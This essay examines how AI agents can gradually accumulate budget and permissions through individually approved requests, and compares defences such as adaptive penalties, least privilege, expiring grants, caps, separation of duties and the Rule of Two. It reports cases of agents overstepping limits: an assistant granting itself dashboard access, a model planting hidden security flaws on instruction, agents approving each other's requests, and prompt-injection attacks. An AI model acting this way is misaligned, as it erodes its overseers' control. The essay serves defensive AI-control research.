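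It also contains a text to show the model, made up of short stories marked as good or bad examples. One could be about the data pipeline, with an agent noticing that it is using more resources every day than it needs. It could drop to 80% of its present use with no significant downside, or to 45% if it accepted being slow and stupid. It drops to 80%, since being responsive also helps its principal, and asks whether that is the right trade-off.

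This goes further than a rule against taking more than the task needs. The pipeline agent would satisfy that rule at every step, because each 3% rise had a decent reason. The agent in the story checks its total use and raises the matter without being asked. Such an agent might tell the manager that its login and its place on the reviewer list now let it approve its own budget, which nobody else in the company has noticed.

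Whether an agent avoids small gains in power depends on how it judges what it needs. If training punished failed jobs much more than unused permissions, the agent may sincerely conclude that it needs all its permissions. A story can't show how a trained model would behave after months or years of real work.

### Trials with language-model agents

The original penalties need the agent's best possible score under each extra goal, which nobody can calculate for a language model working on a real codebase. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of attainable utility preservation and replace those scores with ratings from weaker AI models:

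penalty(a) = sum over reviewers of |rating of a − rating of the cautious default|

The system chooses the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ × penalty(a), where U(a) is the agent's own rating of the action. The weight λ is no longer fixed but changes after each step by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 if the step was harmful and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. The system therefore becomes more cautious after a harmful step and less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm falls to α or below, whatever situations arise, provided that the default is harmless and a high enough λ always returns the system to it.

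In the main test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems, each with a different amount of effort. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a smaller model rated each fix after seeing it with four random files from the project. The least thorough fix, which never contained a planted flaw, served as the default.

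| Setting | Flawed fixes accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method closely met its targets but greatly reduced useful work. At the 5% setting, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have by always choosing the default. The trade-off was milder in a text game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. With α at 0.15, the agent's violation rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty, and its score was about the same.

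These trials show that a penalty of this form can restrain a language-model agent, but the penalty was based on reviewers' ratings of how suspicious a piece of code looked or how ethical a move was, not on the agent's power. Nobody measured the agent's budget or permissions. The penalty also compares each action only with the cautious default at that moment. If the reviewers see little difference between a 3% rise and no rise, they add almost nothing to the penalty.

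The automatic adjustment could make a build-up easier. Nothing visibly goes wrong when the manager grants a 3% rise, so the loss is 0. With the η of 0.3 used in the software test and an α of 0.05, each quiet step lowers λ by 0.015. A hundred such steps lower it by 1.5, or to zero if it started at 1.5 or less, and at zero the penalty disappears. The manager relaxed similarly after a year without an incident. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, and that in many real settings people learn of harm late, rarely or from a fallible judge. A designer could define the loss as holding more than some fixed total, so that λ rose once the agent passed it. But somebody would have to choose that total and keep count of everything the agent held, including what other people had given it.

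## Which limits on permissions and resources would stop the build-up?

A company can limit what an agent can hold without changing its objective. An expiry date or a spending cap applies equally to the first request and the hundredth, even if the manager approving them is tired. But the software that grants access has to enforce the limit, because a written instruction to the agent is a weak barrier. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model rule on 150 proposed actions five times. The models let through 78.1% of the dangerous actions, and one treated the words "please execute this" as approval. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested how well four models managed their own privileges under attack. On average, attacks succeeded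 90.55% of the time against agents that chose one action at a time and 79.05% against agents that planned first.

### Only what the present task needs

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its task keeps changing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that uses a broad access token for GitHub, where its user's code is stored. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, but a token restricted to those two wouldn't let the assistant do its next job, fixing a failed build.

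Software can instead work out the permissions afresh for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs. The study used 600 invented office tasks, keeping 100 for testing, and weighted riskier permissions up to three times as heavily as safe ones. Compared with giving every agent every permission, limiting each agent to its department's permissions cut the weighted total by 27.9%. Adding the model's predictions brought the reduction to 84.4%, but that figure includes permissions the system wrongly withheld, and 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

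Noyan compared the trained model with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that had seen six examples. Looser settings left fewer tasks short but gave out more excess permissions:

| Model and setting | Average excess per task, weighted by risk | Tasks that got everything they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, strictest | 0.42 | 73% |
| Trained model, recommended | 0.53 | 79% |
| Trained model, loosest | 0.97 | 84% |
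| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 90% |

Before the tests, Noyan had decided that fewer than 10% of tasks should fall short. No setting achieved this.

In the data pipeline, per-task permissions would have kept the agent off the shared login from the first request. The nightly jobs only need to read sales records and write certain tables, so the agent would have received a narrow account and gained nothing when the administrator put the shared account on the reviewer list. Setting up that account would have taken an engineer's time and perhaps meant a few more nights of failed jobs. All hundred budget rises would still have gone through, because each matched what the jobs needed at the time.

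In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for a task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether each change narrows or widens what the agent may do. Narrower rules take effect at once, and wider ones need approval. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. The agents remained about as useful on both. Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

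*Progent* guarantees that an agent's permissions never grow without approval, but the pipeline agent's permissions never did either, so this guarantee would not have stopped its build-up. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee is only as good as the rules, and people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

### Permissions that run out

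Under Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and borrows the rest. Permissions are weighted 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and the longest loan is 60 minutes divided by the weight. An agent can therefore read for an hour but write for only 20 minutes before it has to ask again. The product leader Vivek Vuppala goes further in a Biometric Update article, *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. When an employee asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard, the assistant receives the right to submit one request for that dashboard, and that right expires if unused.

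Expiry dates help remove permissions and budget increases that were needed only temporarily. The pipeline agent once asked for more money to reprocess a month of records, which took only days. If 33 of the 100 rises had temporary reasons like this and lapsed, the other 67 would bring the budget to about $725 a day instead of $1,922. The shared login would also have lapsed soon after the company fixed its password problem, unless somebody had renewed it out of habit.

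The drawback is the number of renewals. If each rise had to be renewed separately every month, the manager would eventually face 67 renewals a month on top of the new requests, and he would probably approve them in a batch without looking. A single renewal for the whole budget would be less work and would show him the total increase. With eight rises a month, the first renewal would be for $127 a day and the third for $203, up from an original $100. The form would have to show the original $100, since a comparison with the previous month would hide the total increase again.

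### A cap on the total

In the same proposal, an agent pays for the permissions it has borrowed out of a budget that refills at a steady rate:

cost per minute = m × sum over borrowed permissions of (h × w)

Here w is the weight of a permission. The factor h rises if the agent has made many requests recently, and m rises as the agent gets closer to holding a forbidden combination. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed. Since the cost depends on the total held, asking for ten permissions one at a time is no cheaper than asking for all ten at once. Parkinson and colleagues derive a limit from this:

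weight × minutes held ≤ starting budget + refill rate × minutes + top-ups approved by the owner

In the paper's example, the budget starts at 600 and refills at 5 a minute. Over a day, the agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800, which allows it to hold permissions with an average total weight of about 5.4, or roughly one write permission and two read permissions. In a simulated attack, an instruction hidden in a public comment made the agent request access to one private repository after another, a minute apart. It got access to eight before the budget ran too low for a ninth. The owner then received one request covering 22 repositories, which looked very odd for an agent meant to summarise comments. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the scheme on real agents.

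The last term in the limit is its weak point, since an owner who approves every top-up has no limit. The usual objection to caps is that approved steps can raise them too. Suppose the company caps the pipeline's budget at $300 a day, about what its new sales regions justify. The cap stops the 38th rise, which would have brought the budget to about $307. Reports may then run late until somebody decides what to do. If the manager raises the cap by 3% whenever the agent reaches it, the budget keeps growing as it would have without a cap.

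Raising the cap in large steps works better. Suppose it starts at $200, and the only way to raise it is for the finance director to double it. The agent then reaches the cap at its 24th, 47th, 71st and 94th requests, so the director makes four decisions instead of a hundred. She may still approve all four, possibly with good reason, but she will know each time that she is doubling the budget.

A cap also limits only amounts, not kinds of action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a software subscription so it can keep working. The seller and the price might both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

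### Rules that depend on what the agent already holds

Some rules grant or refuse a request based on what the requester already has. In the classic example from finance, an analyst who has seen one oil company's secrets shouldn't advise its rival. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) sorts companies into groups of competitors and keeps a record of everyone's past access. A new analyst may open any company's files. Once she has opened one oil company's files, she can still open a bank's, but the system refuses her those of a rival oil company.

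In the pipeline, the right to submit budget requests and the right to approve them could form one such group. The shared account had already submitted requests, so the system would have refused to add it to the reviewer list. Brewer and Nash insist that the rule apply to the user and not to each program the user runs, since otherwise a user could open both rivals' files through two programs. The pipeline has the same gap, because the agent and the checking program share one account.

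They also prove that the rule requires at least as many people as there are companies in a group of competitors. It requires more if people choose badly, because if every analyst picks Oil Company A, nobody is left to see B's files. The pipeline would need at least two accounts, and if both had submitted requests, neither could approve any until somebody created a third.

Information can also leak indirectly. One analyst may copy Oil Company A's secrets into a bank's file, where a colleague who knows Oil Company B's secrets reads them. Brewer and Nash therefore restrict writing as well. According to Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992), the original rule lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. An agent that reads from many sources and fills many tables couldn't work under that rule.

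Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three abilities: processing input from untrusted sources, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, collect private data and send it away. The pipeline agent arguably has all three from the first day, because it reads suppliers' files, handles sales records and writes tables. Meta's remedy in that case is human approval, which the pipeline already has. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges.

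Parkinson and colleagues build the rule of two into their scheme and also track what the agent has read during a session. If an agent has read both untrusted text and private data, it can't publish anything in that session, even after it has given up both read permissions. This is stricter than checking only the agent's current permissions, but it also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project.

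Noyan tested outright bans on combinations of permissions, assuming an attacker had got past the trained model. The bans reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair. They were blocked because the departments held both permissions and the rule took one away. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when an agent that has used the first tries to use it, but did not test this. In the pipeline, the agent would keep its place on the reviewer list, and the system would stop it when it first tried to approve a request. This would interfere less with legitimate work than refusing the place, but the agent would still hold the dangerous combination if the check ever failed.

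### Separating acting from approving

Separation of duties assigns these roles in advance, so that whoever proposes a sensitive action never approves it. Jing built a version for agents in which one component drafts an action, a second decides whether to allow it, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the log afterwards. Each approval works once and covers only the exact file or command that the second component saw. Testing showed that both restrictions were needed. In the first version, an agent could get a file approved and then change it, and a later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval.

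Jing tested the design on 313 cases. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with no controls and 7.7% of the time with all of them. The separation of roles and its checks reduced the rate only to 30.8%. The rest of the reduction came from the sandbox, a closed environment in which the operating system blocks changes outside certain folders. The system also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The 7.7% figure relies partly on a simulated sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real one, 7.6% succeeded, but the simulation had predicted none of those five successes, so the similar rates are weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than they appear.

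Separating the roles would have kept the agent's account off the reviewer list, but it would have created a backlog while the human reviewers were on leave. Biometric Update's article suggests naming a backup approver for such absences. It also describes a test in which an assistant was told that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had asked it to.

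The separation would not have stopped any of the budget rises, because the manager and the agent were already separate. When several agents share the work, they can also get around the rule by approving one another's requests, according to an industry analysis cited by Jing. Two pipeline agents that approved each other's 3% rises would satisfy the rule, so the approver has to be independent of the requester, not merely a different program.

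### Justifying everything from zero

In a zero-based review, every permission ends on a fixed date unless somebody gives a new reason for it. Unlike in ordinary expiry, the reviewer sees the agent's permissions side by side. Excess permissions are common. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

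A quarterly review of the pipeline would show, on one page, that a single account can both submit and approve budget requests. But if the administrator had granted the seat just after a review, the agent could have approved 24 of its own 3% rises before the next one, enough to double its budget.

What the reviewer accepts as a reason also matters. Parkinson and colleagues propose removing permissions that an agent hasn't used for some time, and asking the owner whether to make frequently borrowed ones permanent. They warn that frequent use shows a need but doesn't establish that the agent can safely hold the permission permanently, and that "individually reasonable additions can accumulate". Removing unused permissions also gives an agent that wants to keep them a reason to use them all. The pipeline's budget would pass any test of use, since the agent spends all $1,922. An engineer who understands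 the jobs would have to assess whether they could run on less.

### What standards bodies recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes least privilege and separation of duties in its catalogue of security controls. According to Biometric Update, NIST's proposed principles for managing agents' identities call for separating the component that decides what to attempt from the one that decides what is allowed. Jing reports that a verification standard for AI systems from the security organisation OWASP requires ordinary software to make access decisions for agents instead of leaving them to the model. A draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends that agents request permissions when they need them, with a stated purpose, a narrow scope and an expiry date.

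OpenAI's guide likewise says that sensitive actions should need a new grant or stronger approval "rather than silently expanding reach". These recommendations would deal with the login and the reviewer's seat, but none, as described in these sources, limits the total an agent may gain through new grants.

### Broad access and helper agents

The main practical objection to narrow permissions is that a useful agent needs broad access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why least privilege is harder for agents than for ordinary software. An ordinary program does a known job, so its developers can list what access it needs, whereas a language model can do the work of many programs. Checks on individual tools work when each tool has a defined meaning, but they work poorly for agents that operate a browser or phone by clicking on the screen.

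Noyan replies that an agent's task arrives as text, which software can read to choose permissions. Companies never managed this for employees. The reply is convincing for a data pipeline, which has a limited set of jobs, but less so for an assistant that might do anything. Even in Noyan's tests, about one task in five lacked a permission it needed. If each of those tasks leads to another approval prompt, the company brings back some of the problem it was trying to remove.

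Limits on one agent also achieve little if it can pass work to another. Parkinson and colleagues therefore charge any helper's permissions to its parent's budget and apply the parent's history to the helper. For the purposes of the cap, this settles what counts as a helper, which was a problem for Armstrong's robots. A second pipeline program, for example, would share the first one's $300. But the method assumes that all access passes through the software that issues permissions. A tool that keeps an old login of its own, or a helper that belongs to another company, breaks this assumption. Parkinson and colleagues call it their most demanding assumption and leave sharing across owners to future research.

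### Influence has no meter

Permission systems can limit money and computing time, which a program can count, and logins, which either work or don't. They can't withdraw the agent's influence over people, because they never granted it. For example, the pipeline manager trusts the agent's weekly summaries, and the engineers who could have managed without the agent have left.

An agent can keep information it has read after losing permission to read it, which creates a similar difficulty. Parkinson and colleagues handle this by tracking past access until the agent's session ends and its memory is wiped. Wiping the agent's memory doesn't change what the manager remembers of its year of good service.

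A company can still limit some things that come with influence. It could cap the number of outsiders the agent may write to, or forbid it to take over a job unless an engineer has run that job by hand in the past three months. The second rule would take some engineering time but keep it easy to refuse the agent, which matters more for the pipeline than most of the other limits. Numerical limits like these still miss a great deal, since one persuasive message to the right person can achieve more than a thousand routine ones. In Jing's tests, when the sandbox refused an action, the agent asked for wider access and failed because no person was there to approve it. Jing notes that the result might differ with someone there, since "humans are persuadable".

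### Carlsmith on how far restriction can go

In an essay on limiting the options open to AI systems, Carlsmith argues that the central difficulty is that a very capable system might gain power in ways people couldn't have thought of beforehand or couldn't recognise as they happened. Blocking routes to power in advance is especially hard, because designers have to find every route, while an overseer only has to recognise the one in use.

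A ban on combinations of permissions covers only the combinations that somebody foresaw, and nobody at the company foresaw that a login and a place on a reviewer list would let an agent approve its own budget. A cap on total spending doesn't require that foresight, because it applies whatever the agent plans to do with the money, as long as the agent can't get money from elsewhere.

Carlsmith also discusses checking only a sample of an AI's actions, which fails if the AI needs just a few. If the overseer checks one action in ten, a plan of five actions has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding every check. In a build-up of a hundred requests, at least one would almost certainly be checked, but this helps less than it seems, because that request would look as reasonable as the others.

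Carlsmith thinks people would need help from other superhuman systems to close off a superintelligence's options, and systems they couldn't trust might collude with the superintelligence. He is therefore sceptical of relying on restriction alone at that level, and most hopeful about restricting earlier, weaker systems. Even partial restriction can help, since an AI has less reason to seek power if it is less likely to succeed.

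He also favours making cooperation more attractive, for instance by giving an AI something it wants if it reports its own misbehaviour. But he warns that rewarding an AI with resources or freedoms can conflict with the restrictions. An agent given a larger computing budget for good conduct would gain power through another approved action.
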